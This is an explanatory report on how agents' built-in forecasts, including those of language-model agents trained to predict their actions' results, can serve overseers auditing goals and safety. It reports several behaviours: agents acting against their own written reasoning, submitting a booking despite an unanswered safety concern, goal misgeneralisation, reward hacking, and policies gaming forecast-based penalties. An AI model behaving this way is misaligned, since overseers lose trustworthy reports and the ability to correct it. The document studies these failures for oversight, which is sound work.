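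An overseer who trains a new agent can use both. Suppose the garden robot has a head that forecasts visits to the flower bed. The overseer fits a probe for the same event and edits the activations to represent a higher chance of a visit. If the head's forecast rises but the robot takes its usual route even when the flower penalty is high, the head is probably using information that the robot doesn't act on. If the robot switches to the corridor, the forecast and the choice probably depend on the same information. But the edit might have changed something else, such as how far away the parcel appears to be. The overseer should therefore check that the other forecasts stay the same and that random edits of the same size don't change the route.

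## Language-model agents trained to predict the results of their actions

A language-model agent's state is text that includes the task, its earlier actions and their results. Its next action is also text, such as a terminal command, and the environment returns an observation, such as a list of files or an error message. Because language models already predict text, researchers can train an agent to predict this observation. The prediction can then be an ordinary sentence instead of a number for each event that a designer listed.

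A world model predicts how an action will change the agent's environment. Most forecasts in this line of work cover only the result of the next action, like a general value function with a discount of 0. They leave out the agent's later choices, so an overseer can learn less from them about where the agent is heading than from a belief map. Looking further ahead requires chaining forecasts together, with the agent choosing its next action as if the predicted result had occurred.

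Only a forecast made by the agent's own model could record what that model expects. A forecast from another model may be useful for safety, but it provides no direct evidence about the agent.

### Learning from the terminal's replies

Many language-model agents are trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The agent attempts the same task several times, and the training program compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If 4 of 16 attempts earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25. Training makes the actions in the four successful attempts more likely and the others less likely. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average and the agent learns nothing, even though the terminal may have returned pages of output.

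Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, put that output to use by adding a second loss:

total loss = GRPO loss on the agent's actions + λ × prediction loss on the terminal's replies

The prediction loss is the average of −log p over the tokens (words or parts of words) that the terminal printed, where p is the probability the model gave each token beforehand. The value of −log p is 0.69 for a token the model gave a 50% chance and 0.11 for one it gave 90%. The network already computes these probabilities as it processes the transcript, so the loss adds very little computation.

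On the 89 terminal tasks of TerminalBench-2.0, the share of successful attempts by Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights, rose from 2.70% with GRPO alone to 5.17%. For Qwen3-14B, it rose from 5.17% to 10.79%. A third model, which had already learned from about 15,000 expert demonstrations, improved only from 7.64% to 7.87%.

The agents learned to predict the results of their actions. Qwen3-8B's prediction loss fell from 0.29 to 0.07 on replies recorded from a larger model's attempts at tasks like those in training. GRPO alone raised the same model's success on such tasks from 34.2% to 54.9% but barely changed this loss, so an agent can get much better at acting without getting much better at predicting.

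The weight λ had to be small. Values from 0.01 to 0.05 worked, but at 0.2 the agent in some runs settled on actions whose results were easy to predict but useless for the task. This is an extreme case of the problem with any shared loss, which is that training the forecast also changes what the agent does.

*Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes PaW, a method that uses a similar loss but reduces its weight as the agent succeeds more often. PaW applies the loss only to the replies that followed actions the agent was unsure about. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, PaW raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate from 77.6% with GRPO to 80.6%. Over a stronger baseline, it raised the rate from 90.8% to 91.8%.

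PaW also changes the loss, because replies contain unpredictable details such as random identifiers. It replaces −log p with 1 − p, which reduces the influence of unlikely tokens on training, and ignores tokens whose probability already exceeds a cut-off. This helps the agent learn but makes its predicted probabilities less accurate. If a cupboard holds a mug 70% of the time and is otherwise empty, the usual loss is lowest when the model gives the mug a 70% chance. PaW's loss instead pushes the probability of the more likely outcome towards the cut-off, whatever its true chance.

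In both methods, the model that chooses actions can also forecast their results, but neither agent writes a forecast while working. It outputs an action and waits for the real reply. An overseer could obtain a forecast by letting the model keep writing after its action, where the reply would normally appear. The same weights produce the action and the forecast, but the forecast is written second, so its text can't have influenced the choice of action.

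### Rewarding forecasts that match

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) presents RWML, a method that trains a model to forecast the results of actions as a task of its own. Given a situation and an action, the model reasons in writing and then writes the reply it expects. A separate program converts the predicted and actual replies into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The model gets a reward of 1 if the two lists are close enough and 0 otherwise. The same model is then trained to complete tasks.

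RWML alone raised a 7-billion-weight model's success rate on ALFWorld from 13.0% to 32.6%, without any reward for completing tasks. After the second stage, the agent reached 87.9%, compared with 81.0% for one trained only on task success. On τ²-Bench, where an agent handles customer-service requests, another model reached 43.7% with both stages and 38.0% when trained only on task success. RWML rewards predictions for matching the meaning of replies, not their exact wording. When the researchers instead trained the ALFWorld model to reproduce replies word for word, its success rate fell to 2.8%.

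The acting model makes these forecasts too, but it learns to make them before it learns the task. Training on the task then changes the model's weights without testing its forecasts again. When an overseer asks the finished agent for a forecast, the answer may therefore partly reflect the model as it was before that training.

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text world models, argues that the aim should be to predict a state that leads the agent to the same decisions as the real one, rather than to match the recorded reply. BehR, a method in the survey, rewards a forecast if a fixed agent would be about as likely to take the recorded next action after reading the forecast as after reading the real reply. *Model What Matters* (2026) makes a related change to the extra-loss approach by training the agent to predict only the parts of a reply that are useful for future decisions.

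This selection makes sense for performance but brings back the flower-bed problem. An agent indifferent to flowers would make the same decision whether or not the forecast mentioned them, so its training would do little to make it mention them.

### Training on the wrong replies

All these gains could have a cause other than better prediction, because forecasting practice also trains a model to reason about actions and to write in the required format. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) separated these effects by repeating RWML-style training with deliberately bad rewards. They rewarded the model for matching a real reply from some other moment in one version, and decided each reward by a coin flip in another.

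They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 examples from ALFWorld and then let each agent attempt every task 64 times. Another language model judged whether the agents' forecasts were correct on 1,200 new examples. These are the results when the prompt listed the available actions:

| Training | Correct forecasts | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.75% | 11.48% | 56.20% |
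| True replies | 57.00% | 37.30% | 83.94% |
| Mismatched replies | 27.25% | 34.55% | 83.21% |
| Coin flips | 52.75% | 30.41% | 87.23% |

Training on mismatched replies made the forecasts much worse than no training, yet it tripled the success rate. Correct replies added only 2.75 points. When the prompt didn't list the actions, the agent trained on correct replies did worst of the three, succeeding in 8.95% of attempts, compared with 14.52% for mismatched replies and 14.34% for coin flips.

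Che and colleagues found the same pattern in ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks. Mismatched replies cut forecast accuracy there from 71.67% to 10.08%, but cut the success rate only from 1.65% to 1.14%. They also found it with a different training method, in which the agent imitates a teacher that has seen the true or mismatched reply.

Training changed the agents' behavior in ways that don't depend on correct forecasts. The agents compared more possible actions in their written reasoning and spent far less time in repeated cycles. On ALFWorld, the share of steps spent in these cycles fell from 24.7% to between 1.9% and 3.3%.

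The audit also provides evidence about whether agents use their forecasts. At 710 fixed points in ALFWorld games, the agent trained on true replies favoured the real next observation far more strongly than the agent trained on mismatched ones, but the two chose similar actions after writing out their reasoning. In one game, the agent trained on mismatched replies had to heat an apple. It wrote that the microwave wouldn't work, then used it to heat the apple and completed the task. An overseer who assumed the agent was acting on what it wrote would have been wrong.

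Correct forecasts did give the best rate of success per attempt when the actions were listed. Che and colleagues also cite a study of Rubik's cubes in which models that represented the cube's state better gained more from later reinforcement learning. The audit did not test the extra-loss methods. Shrivastava and colleagues compared their agents with others that had the same reinforcement learning, so general practice at the task can't explain the gains. But they did not try mismatched replies, so some of the benefit could still come from adding an extra loss, whatever its content.

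### Forecasts as a safety check

Predictive guardrails use a forecast directly in the agent's decision. Before the agent acts, a world model predicts whether the proposed action will break a safety rule, now or later. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that had no such forecast, agents that could ask for one, and agents whose actions had to pass a check. If the check blocked an action, the agent had to propose another.

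One test set, HarnessAudit, covers digital office work with rules about tools, files and private information. The scores run from 0 to 100:

| Acting model | Safety, no forecast | Safety, optional forecast | Safety, required check | Completion, no forecast | Completion, required check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.81 | 73.40 | 85.10 | 83.63 | 82.41 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.51 | 70.12 | 72.20 | 88.07 | 88.16 |
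| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.41 | 62.54 | 74.50 | 85.69 | 77.26 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.51 | 75.12 | 78.29 | 89.81 | 85.15 |

The required check improved safety for all four models but reduced the amount of work three of them completed. The benefit did not reliably extend to IS-Bench, a set of simulated household tasks, where the share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe rose from 20.38% to 32.98% for Gemini but fell for the other three models. The check also made the models process 6.3 times as much text on office work and 3.2 times as much on household tasks.

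Optional forecasts helped little. On office work, agents requested one in 25% to 47% of runs. They changed their next action after 88% to 95% of the forecasts they received, but at most 20% of the recorded corrections turned an unsafe action into a safe one, so a changed action is weak evidence that an agent has understood a warning.

By default, the same model proposed the action and forecast its results, in separate calls. The forecasting call had its own instructions and could include safety rules. Its answer shows what the model predicts when asked about risk, which may differ from what it expected when it chose the action. In other runs, Zhao and colleagues paired Qwen3.5-27B with a different forecaster, whose predictions can't record Qwen's expectations.

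### Missing risks further ahead

Zhao and colleagues also tested seven forecasting models on recorded runs, asking each whether a particular later action would be risky. The models forecast up to six actions ahead for office work and three for household tasks, counting the proposed action as the first.

The forecasters often had fairly high overall accuracy but missed many of the risky actions. Similarly, the taxi forecasts included some large individual errors despite their low average error. Several models caught a much smaller share of risks after the first action, although the decline wasn't steady. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate agents' environments, was comparatively stable when it judged a later action directly.

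To predict a risk four actions ahead, the forecaster has to predict both how the environment will respond and what the agent will do. A forecaster with a perfect model of the environment would still fail if it mispredicted the agent's next actions. Belief maps and per-step forecasts avoid this problem by learning about a particular policy, but they have to be trained for that policy.

### Whether the agent heeds the warning

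Zhao and colleagues tested whether the content of the forecasts mattered by altering it for Qwen3.5-27B on office work. Compared with the normal check, replacing the explanation with unrelated text raised the safety score by 3.46 points and lowered completion by 10.49 points. They take this as evidence that safety gains need not come from faithful use of the forecast.

This test removed only the forecaster's reasons and advice and kept its original verdict of "risky" or "safe". The result therefore shows that the system could stay safe without a sensible explanation, but not that the verdict had no effect.

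They also reversed the verdict itself, which gave a safety score of 90.1 and a completion score of 13.7. The safety score is probably high because an agent that gets so little done has few chances to break rules.

In another test, the researchers replaced the forecast with the real result of trying the action in a separate copy of the environment. The safety score was 84.7, about the same as with ordinary forecasts. Agents still broke rules later in their runs, so knowing the correct result of one action was not enough to keep the whole run safe. The recorded reasoning suggests another weakness, since one agent treated a forecast of zero risk as confirmation and published a document without checking further.

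### Learning from the value of a predicted state

*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives forecasts a more direct role in training. Its method, WM-PPO, extends PPO, an older actor-critic method that does learn a value function. The only reward is 1 for completing the task, without discounting, so the critic's value for a state is its estimate of the chance of success from there.

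At each step, the agent samples four possible actions and performs the first. A world model predicts the reply to each distinct action, and the critic values the state that would follow:

estimated value of an action = critic's value of the predicted next state

Training then makes the action with the highest value more likely. The average of the four values serves as an extra target for the critic's estimate of the current state. To avoid learning from unreliable comparisons, the program replays some games from the middle with a different action and records which choice led to success. It gives more weight to comparisons in which the gap between values is of a size that has recently proved right.

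One ScienceWorld task requires the agent to select a non-living thing and move it into a box. The game lets the agent select air and continue, but air can't go in the box. The critics gave the predicted state after this choice a value between 0.03 and 0.34, compared with 0.54 to 0.80 for walking to the hallway. When the game was actually continued from each choice, the agent succeeded in 0 of 24 games after selecting air and in 19 of 24 after going to the hallway.

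With a 4-billion-weight model and a similar amount of real experience, WM-PPO succeeded in 87.5% of ALFWorld games, compared with 63.5% for ordinary PPO. On ScienceWorld, the figures were 52.9% and 39.3%. PaW, which Gao and colleagues ran for comparison, nearly matched WM-PPO on ALFWorld (85.4%) but scored slightly below ordinary PPO on ScienceWorld (35.6%). WM-PPO used 2.7 to 3.8 times as much GPU time as PPO.

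Here, unlike in the audit, the quality of the forecasts clearly affected the agent. In a preliminary test on ALFWorld, Gao and colleagues had an agent choose among four candidate actions by the critic's value of the state each would lead to. The agent succeeded in 70.4% of games when given the real next states, 66.4% with a trained world model and 61.7% with an untrained one. Choosing the most common of the four actions gave 56.9%. The result probably differs from the audit's because WM-PPO calculates its preferences from the forecasts, whereas RWML relies on practice at forecasting carrying over to acting.

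Forecasters also need updating as the agent changes. In a simpler version of WM-PPO without the extra critic target, freezing the world model after its first training reduced success on ScienceWorld from 47.2% to 38.7%, although the frozen version had only one training run. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar decline when a model was trained to propose better ways of training other models. A separate, frozen language model forecast how much each proposal would help, and these forecasts served as the reward. When the forecaster had access to only a fixed set of past experiments, its ranking of new proposals eventually became worse than random. Running some of the top-rated proposals and adding the results to its records largely prevented this.

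The policy, critic and world model in WM-PPO share a frozen base model, but each has its own trained weights, and only the policy acts after training. The forecasts therefore come from the world model rather than the policy. An overseer who kept the critic and world model could still see which predicted results had made an action look good in training. Like a belief map, these predictions concern the information behind the agent's preferences, but they are not guaranteed to match the final policy.

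### Sentences compared with numbers

A written forecast can name an outcome that nobody listed in advance. A robot whose only prediction output covers flower beds can't warn about a child's drawing on the path, but a language model can mention it. In one of Zhao and colleagues' recorded runs, an agent with no forecasting tool was arranging a group booking. It wrote that checking with the supplier first would be safer, but submitted the booking while its question was still unanswered. It had expressed a concern that no designer had assigned to an output.

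When a written prediction doesn't mention the flower bed, the omission is even harder to interpret than a 0 from a prediction head. The model may have predicted that it would avoid the flower bed, made no prediction about it, or left it out as unimportant. Written predictions are also harder to check. A program can check a predicted number of visits by counting, but checking a sentence takes judgement, and Che and colleagues used another language model for this.

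The larger difference is that no equation connects a sentence to a value. An overseer can check a belief map against the Q-values, but can't use an equation to check "The file will be deleted" against the agent's preference for deleting it. GRPO doesn't even provide a learned value for comparison because, as Shrivastava and colleagues note, it uses the group's average reward instead of a learned value function. The RWML experiments and the audit's main experiments also used GRPO, and Lu and colleagues used it along with a related group-based method. For agents trained this way, an overseer can still test whether a forecast is accurate and whether changing it changes the action.

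Agents with a critic offer a partial connection. WM-PPO assigns a number to the state that each predicted reply would produce, so an overseer can edit the reply and see how the number changes. Nasir and colleagues trained a grid-world agent to describe its situation in words, including a line that states whether its last action brought it closer to success, took it farther away or made no difference. The label for that line comes from the change in the critic's value. If the value rises by more than a set threshold, the correct word is "closer", even if the agent has moved away from its target on the map. An overseer can compare this word with the critic directly, but the word covers only the last action and reduces the change in value to three categories.

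## From expected outcomes to the objective being pursued

Even when an agent's predictions agree with its values, come true and affect its choices, an overseer may still not know which of the predicted outcomes the agent is trying to bring about. When the garden robot sets off on the shortcut, it predicts that it will reach the parcel, drive onto the flower bed and crush some flowers. At a discount of 0.9, these predictions are 0.81, 0.9 and 0.9. If the robot's aim is to get the parcel, driving onto the bed is a means and crushing the flowers is a side effect. The numbers don't distinguish the aim from the means or the side effect, and the aim has the lowest number.

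### Telling aims from side effects

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose that an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, were it guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if the insurer were going to pay regardless. The loss of the car is a side effect, because he would still start the fire if something else were going to destroy the car.

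We can apply this test to the robot, taking as the alternative that it stays at the gate, which is worth 0:

- Suppose the owner will hand over the parcel at step 2 even if the robot stays. Staying is then worth 8.1, as much as going, so the robot intends to get the parcel.
- Suppose a dog will crush the flowers at step 1 whatever the robot does. Staying is still worth 0, so crushing the flowers is a side effect.
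- Suppose someone will carry the robot onto the bed at step 1 if it stays, and it would go on to the parcel from there. Staying is then worth 8.1, so the robot intends to be on the bed.

The last result is deliberate, because Ward and colleagues count the necessary steps towards a goal as intended. In their example, a coffee-fetching robot intends to get the beans, run the machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off first. Their test can therefore identify side effects, but it can't distinguish means from aims. In the parcel example, the owner could make that distinction by handing the robot the parcel and seeing whether it still heads for the bed. If the bed was only a means, the robot no longer has a reason to go there.

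Multiplying the predictions by the reward can't replace these tests. Being on the flower bed and crushing the flowers both contribute 0 to the shortcut's value, so the calculation can't distinguish a means from a side effect. The predicted totals also don't record which event leads to which.

The result also depends on which alternative the action is compared with. Ward and colleagues built on a definition from *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018), which gives the example of a man who chooses between two jobs with the same pay and takes the one that will also impress his girlfriend. He intends both to earn the money and to impress her if the alternative is having no job, but only to impress her if the alternative is the other job. Similarly, the robot's objective in taking the shortcut is to get the parcel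 if the alternative is staying at the gate, but to get it one step sooner if the alternative is taking the corridor.

An agent's beliefs are hard to inspect, so Ward and colleagues also define intention through behaviour: an agent intends an outcome if it would change its policy once an overseer guaranteed that outcome. They prove that this agrees with their belief-based definition if the agent responds optimally to every such guarantee and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so. Real systems don't meet these conditions exactly, and a test can change more than the outcome. In one of their tests, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. It seems more likely that the added sentence made the request look more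 dangerous.

### Likely outcomes and easy ones

Other methods infer intention from how often an agent reaches an outcome. In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) build a simplified map of an agent's behaviour from observations. They use it to measure an intention as the probability that the agent will go on to fulfil a desire that the overseer has proposed. In *Explaining Agent Intentions*, Montese (2026) points out that this probability depends both on how much the agent favours an outcome and on how easy the outcome is to reach, and proposes comparing it with the highest probability the agent could achieve if it chose every action to fulfil the desire.

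The same comparison works for predicted visits. The robot predicts 0.9 visits to the flower bed, but it could get 9 by driving onto the bed and staying there forever, so it isn't trying to spend time among the flowers. The comparison doesn't rule out that it is trying to crush them, because it can crush them only once and does so as early as possible.

Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, found a related error in methods that infer a demonstrator's goal by matching the places the demonstrator visits. They proved that one such method, built on predicted visits, systematically misidentifies what the demonstrator is doing because it ignores how hard each place is to reach. For example, a hall on the way to every room will appear in every demonstration, even when the demonstrator has no interest in it.

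### Working back from values to weights

An overseer who has both the Q-values and the predicted visits can try to calculate what the robot values. Suppose only the parcel and the flower bed can carry reward, with unknown weights p and f. The robot's predictions and values at the gate give one equation for the shortcut and one for the corridor:

0.81p + 0.9f = 8.1

0.729p + 0f = 7.29

The corridor's equation gives p = 10, and substituting this into the shortcut's equation gives f = 0. The robot's objective therefore gives positive weight to the parcel and zero weight to the flowers.

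This answer assumes that nothing else carries reward. If time in the corridor can carry reward too, there are three unknowns and only two equations. Weights of about 7.65 for the parcel, 2.11 for the flower bed and 1 for each step in the corridor also fit, and they make the flower bed's reward positive.

Now suppose the owner replants the garden so that every route crosses a flower bed one step before the parcel. The equations become:

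0.81p + 0.9f = 8.1

0.729p + 0.81f = 7.29

The corridor's equation is now 0.9 times the shortcut's, so it adds no information. Weights of 10 for the parcel and 0 for the flowers fit both equations, as do 0 and 9. Weights of 20 and −9 also fit, which would mean that the flowers count against a route but the parcel outweighs them. More trips of the same kind won't help, because visits to the bed and the parcel always change in proportion.

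Values from other points in the trip might settle the question. The value of being at the parcel would be 10, 0 or 20, depending on the weights, but a program that ends the trip on arrival usually learns no value there. If the robot could wait for a step on the flower bed, waiting would be worth 8.1 to a robot that values only the parcel and 17.1 to one that values only the flowers. But the robot may have little experience of waiting, so its estimate of that value could be poor.

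The overseer may learn nothing new even from a unique solution. Yau and colleagues proved that when the predictions and values are stored in a table and learned with matched updates, the designer's own reward always fits them. The calculation can be more informative for a neural network in a new situation, where the network's values may no longer follow that reward.

### When behaviour identifies a reward

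Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to infer a reward from an agent's behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, calculate how much a policy reveals. They consider an agent that maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random, so it takes every action sometimes and takes better ones more often. Its reward must have the form:

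reward(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[ V(s′) ]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, λ is the size of the randomness bonus, and V is the value of a state. Cao and colleagues prove that for any choice of V, the formula gives a reward that produces exactly the observed policy. With 100 states and two actions in each, there are 200 rewards to find, but the policy provides only 100 independent numbers, which leaves 100 unknown.

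The same theorem implies that an overseer with access to the agent's internals can work out the reward, because the policy and the value function together determine it. But the theorem assumes that the agent is exactly optimal and that the overseer knows how the environment works. A trained network is only approximately optimal, and its value estimates can be wrong.

Cao and colleagues also show that behaviour under two different discounts, or in sufficiently different environments, can identify the reward up to a constant. In the replanted garden, a discount of 0.5 would make the shortcut worth 2.5 to a robot that values the parcel at 10, and 4.5 to one that values the flowers at 9. But the overseer has to know the discounts. In a small test problem, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) found that for any assumed pair of discounts, some reward could explain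 the two observed policies. About 40% of those rewards generalised badly to new tasks.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a condition for telling in advance whether the observations are enough. It uses the rank of a set of equations, which is the number of equations that add new information. The replanted garden has two unknowns but a rank of one. The paper extends the condition to rewards that are weighted sums of known features, as in the robot example.

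If the observations aren't enough, the overseer can choose better ones. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) proves that an observer who can freely redesign how actions change the state needs only a small number of experiments to learn as much about the reward as is theoretically possible. Some ambiguity always remains. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several rewards can fit even unlimited data, and analyses when this matters. An overseer can ignore ambiguity about whether every reward has been doubled, since doubling changes no choices, but the ambiguity between parcel and flowers matters as soon as someone moves the parcel.

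### Agents that learned another goal

Experiments on goal misgeneralisation create this kind of ambiguity on purpose. In the early demonstrations by Langosco and colleagues, an agent played CoinRun, a platform game that rewards only reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers later put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

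An agent that ignores coins still picks some up by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin at the end got the coin in 59.13% of randomised levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Since the trained agent didn't seek out the coin, the paper suggests that it may have done better because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. A prediction head that gave a 59% chance of getting the coin would have been accurate on average, even though the coin was not the agent's aim.

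Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent that came to treat a means as an aim. The agent earned reward only for opening chests in a maze, and each chest used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied how often training must include levels where the intended goal and its substitute require different behavior. Suppose 1% of levels are of this kind, and the return in each level lies between 0 and 1. An agent that pursues the wrong goal in all of them loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that gets within 0.01 of the best possible average can still produce such an agent.

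The alternative they examine trains the agent on levels where its regret is highest. Regret is the gap between the agent's return and the best possible return in that level. An agent with the wrong goal has high regret in levels where that goal and the intended one require different behavior. They prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is close to the lowest achievable will also be close to optimal on any mix of levels.

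The experiments tested regret-based training in three grid worlds, in which a mouse looked for cheese that was usually in a corner, looked for cheese that was usually on a dish, or collected keys to open chests. Separating levels made up between 0.001% and 10% of training levels, plus comparison runs at 0% and 100%. Ordinary training needed about 10% separating levels to work in the corner and chest tasks, and about 1% in the dish task. In the corner task, all the regret-based methods worked at 1%, and some worked below that. In the chest task, one of them did worse than ordinary training because it estimated the best possible return from the agent's own past attempts, which were poor. The approach also needs a reliable reward in the separating levels, which designers may not have.

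Brown and Young examined how an agent's training history affects which features it pursues. Their agents moved through small mazes to reach one type of object, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained on a single goal, and another 96 trained on one goal and then a second. In 276 test environments, each with a different pair of objects, the researchers recorded which object each agent reached first. In 89.73% of the pairs held back from fitting, a single score for each object correctly predicted which of the two an agent would choose more often. The agents had fairly coherent preferences, even though nothing in training required them to rank the objects.

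Shape generally influenced the preferences more than colour, and features of the first goal often kept their value after training on the second. The second effect can be seen in a simplified version of the paper's model, where an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and training raises both equally until the goal object has a value of 4. Training on a red cross gives red 2 and cross 2. If the next goal is a black cross, it already has a value of 2 because of its shape, so training adds only 1 to black and 1 to cross. The black cross then has a value of 4, but the red cross has a value of 5, so the agent prefers its old goal.

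The order of training had an effect, but a version of the model that ignored order predicted preferences nearly as well. The study used one type of network, one training algorithm and one training run for each history.

None of these studies tested whether built-in predictions of events reveal an agent's goal. Langosco and colleagues came closest when they examined the CoinRun agent's critic, but it predicts only reward. On 950 images, the critic gave much higher values near the end of the level, and whether a coin was present made no discernible difference. The critic had also learned the wrong goal, so its values wouldn't have revealed that the agent was missing the coin.

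### Why the predictions may fail too

A prediction of events could fail in the same way. Suppose the CoinRun agent had a head that predicted whether it would get the coin. In training, the agent got the coin whenever it reached the end wall, so the head could learn to base its prediction on the wall alone. In a new level, the head might then predict that the agent would get the coin even as the agent ran past it. To an overseer, the agent would appear to have expected the coin and missed it through bad luck.

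The head could also learn to recognise the coin itself, and the training data wouldn't favour either solution. A low error on ordinary levels is therefore no reason to trust the forecast where the overseer needs it most. Training the head on levels that separate the coin from the wall would help, but if the agent trains on them too, its goal may change. The overseer could instead freeze the agent and train only the head, but the head would then learn, like a probe, what the agent does in the new levels rather than what the agent expected.

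A test situation is useful if the possible goals would lead the agent to act differently in it. These changes to the replanted garden separate three possible aims:

| Change | If the aim is the parcel | If the aim is to be on the bed | If the aim is to crush flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parcel is on a path, away from the bed | Goes to the path | Goes to the bed | Goes to the bed |
| The owner hands over the parcel at the gate | Stays | Goes to the bed | Goes to the bed |
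| The owner hands over the parcel, and the flowers are already flat | Stays | Goes to the bed | Stays |

In the first test, the parcel and the bed should be equally far from the robot, or it may choose whichever is nearer. The owner should also try several starting points, because a robot that sets off from the gate out of habit could look as if it were after the flowers. Abdel Sadek and colleagues provide a good model for such tests. They kept a maze's walls and starting point fixed and moved the cheese through 122 positions to map where each agent succeeded.

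### An audit of the garden robot

An audit could combine these tests with the robot's predictions. The overseer first chooses the outcomes to predict, ideally before training. The list should include the intended goal (reaching the parcel), anything that usually accompanies it in training (being on the bed) and possible harms (crushing flowers). Brown and Young's results suggest adding features of any earlier training goals.

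During training and testing, before the robot moves, the system logs the Q-value of every available action and the predictions for that action from heads behind a stop-gradient.

The overseer then compares the logged forecasts with what happens. For rare harms, it separately scores the forecasts made just before each event. If the overseer knows the weights on the listed outcomes, the weighted forecasts should also add up to the Q-value. Suppose the shortcut has a Q-value of 9 and the parcel accounts for only 8.1. The remaining 0.9 could come from an error in one of the networks or from an outcome that isn't on the list.

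Next come the test gardens. If the robot keeps driving to the bed when the parcel is on the path, its forecasts suggest where to look:

| Forecast before the robot drives to the bed | Possible explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| It will get the parcel | The robot expects the parcel to be there, or the head forecasts the parcel from the bed | Probe the network for the parcel's true position, then edit those activations |
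| It will miss the parcel | The robot is after something else | Hand over the parcel and see whether it still goes |
| It won't go to the bed | The head has lost track of what the policy does | Test whether the head and the policy use the same information |

The result is most telling when the robot is forecast to miss the parcel but goes to the bed anyway, because a mistaken belief about where the parcel is can't easily explain that.

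Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues describe a similar cycle for agents whose internals nobody can inspect. The user proposes some desires, measures how much of the agent's behaviour they explain, and then looks for further desires by examining the situations in which the agent has no apparent intention. The method needs only observations of the agent, so an overseer could run it alongside the audit to look for behaviour that the listed outcomes do not explain.

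### What the audit can miss

An unlisted outcome leaves a gap in the Q-value only if the robot values it, so the audit can miss an unlisted side effect completely.

Unvisited situations cause a similar problem. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) trains agents to do well under the worst reward that still correlates with the designer's reward on the situations a reference policy visits. In situations that policy never visits, the correlation puts no limit on how bad the true reward could be. Likewise, an overseer can't infer from log entries in ordinary gardens what the robot would do in a greenhouse. When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the method gives the worst-case reward as a readable list of weights. An overseer could use this list to choose what to test next, although it covers only features that someone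 has named.

The audit also assumes that the policy follows the values, which may not be true of an actor-critic agent. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall in CoinRun permeable. The critic's value peaked just before the wall, so an agent that followed the critic would have stayed there or come back. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. An overseer who calculated weights from the critic would have concluded that the agent's goal was the wall, but its behaviour fitted a goal of moving right.

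Using the predictions as a training target creates another risk. Suppose the owner penalises the robot whenever its prediction head forecasts more than 0.5 visits to the flower bed. The robot could avoid the penalty by taking another route. But if the penalty can also change the head, training could lower the forecast from 0.9 to 0.5 while the robot drives the same way. A stop-gradient and a head trained only on real events would keep the penalty from changing the head directly, but the policy could still learn to prefer routes where the head underestimates visits.

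Choosing among trained robots by their forecasts has the same effect, but more weakly, because it favours robots whose heads underestimate harm. Comparing forecasts with what happens would reveal underestimates of visible harms, such as crushed flowers, but not of harms that nobody can measure. The overseer could protect part of the audit by keeping some heads' forecasts out of both training and selection.

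### Debugging and accident review

Engineers can find many faults without identifying the agent's goal. The mistrained blackjack agent's belief map showed false odds, and the Tug of War agent's predictions showed why it bought too little defence for its bottom lane. In both cases, the predictions pointed to a gap in the agent's experience.

Predictions can be just as useful for diagnosing an accident. Suppose the robot drives over a tray of seedlings on the flower bed, and the log contains the forecasts it made at the gate. If it forecast no visit to the bed, it hadn't learned where the shortcut went or had failed to recognise the bed, so the engineers should look at its training data and sensors. If it forecast 0.9 visits and those visits contributed nothing to its choice, the reward was missing a penalty. If the visits contributed −0.45 and getting the parcel sooner contributed 0.81, the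 reward included a penalty, but it was too small.

The log is valuable because investigators can't always reconstruct these forecasts later. The robot may have kept learning since making them, and a simulation would show only the robot's route, not its forecasts.

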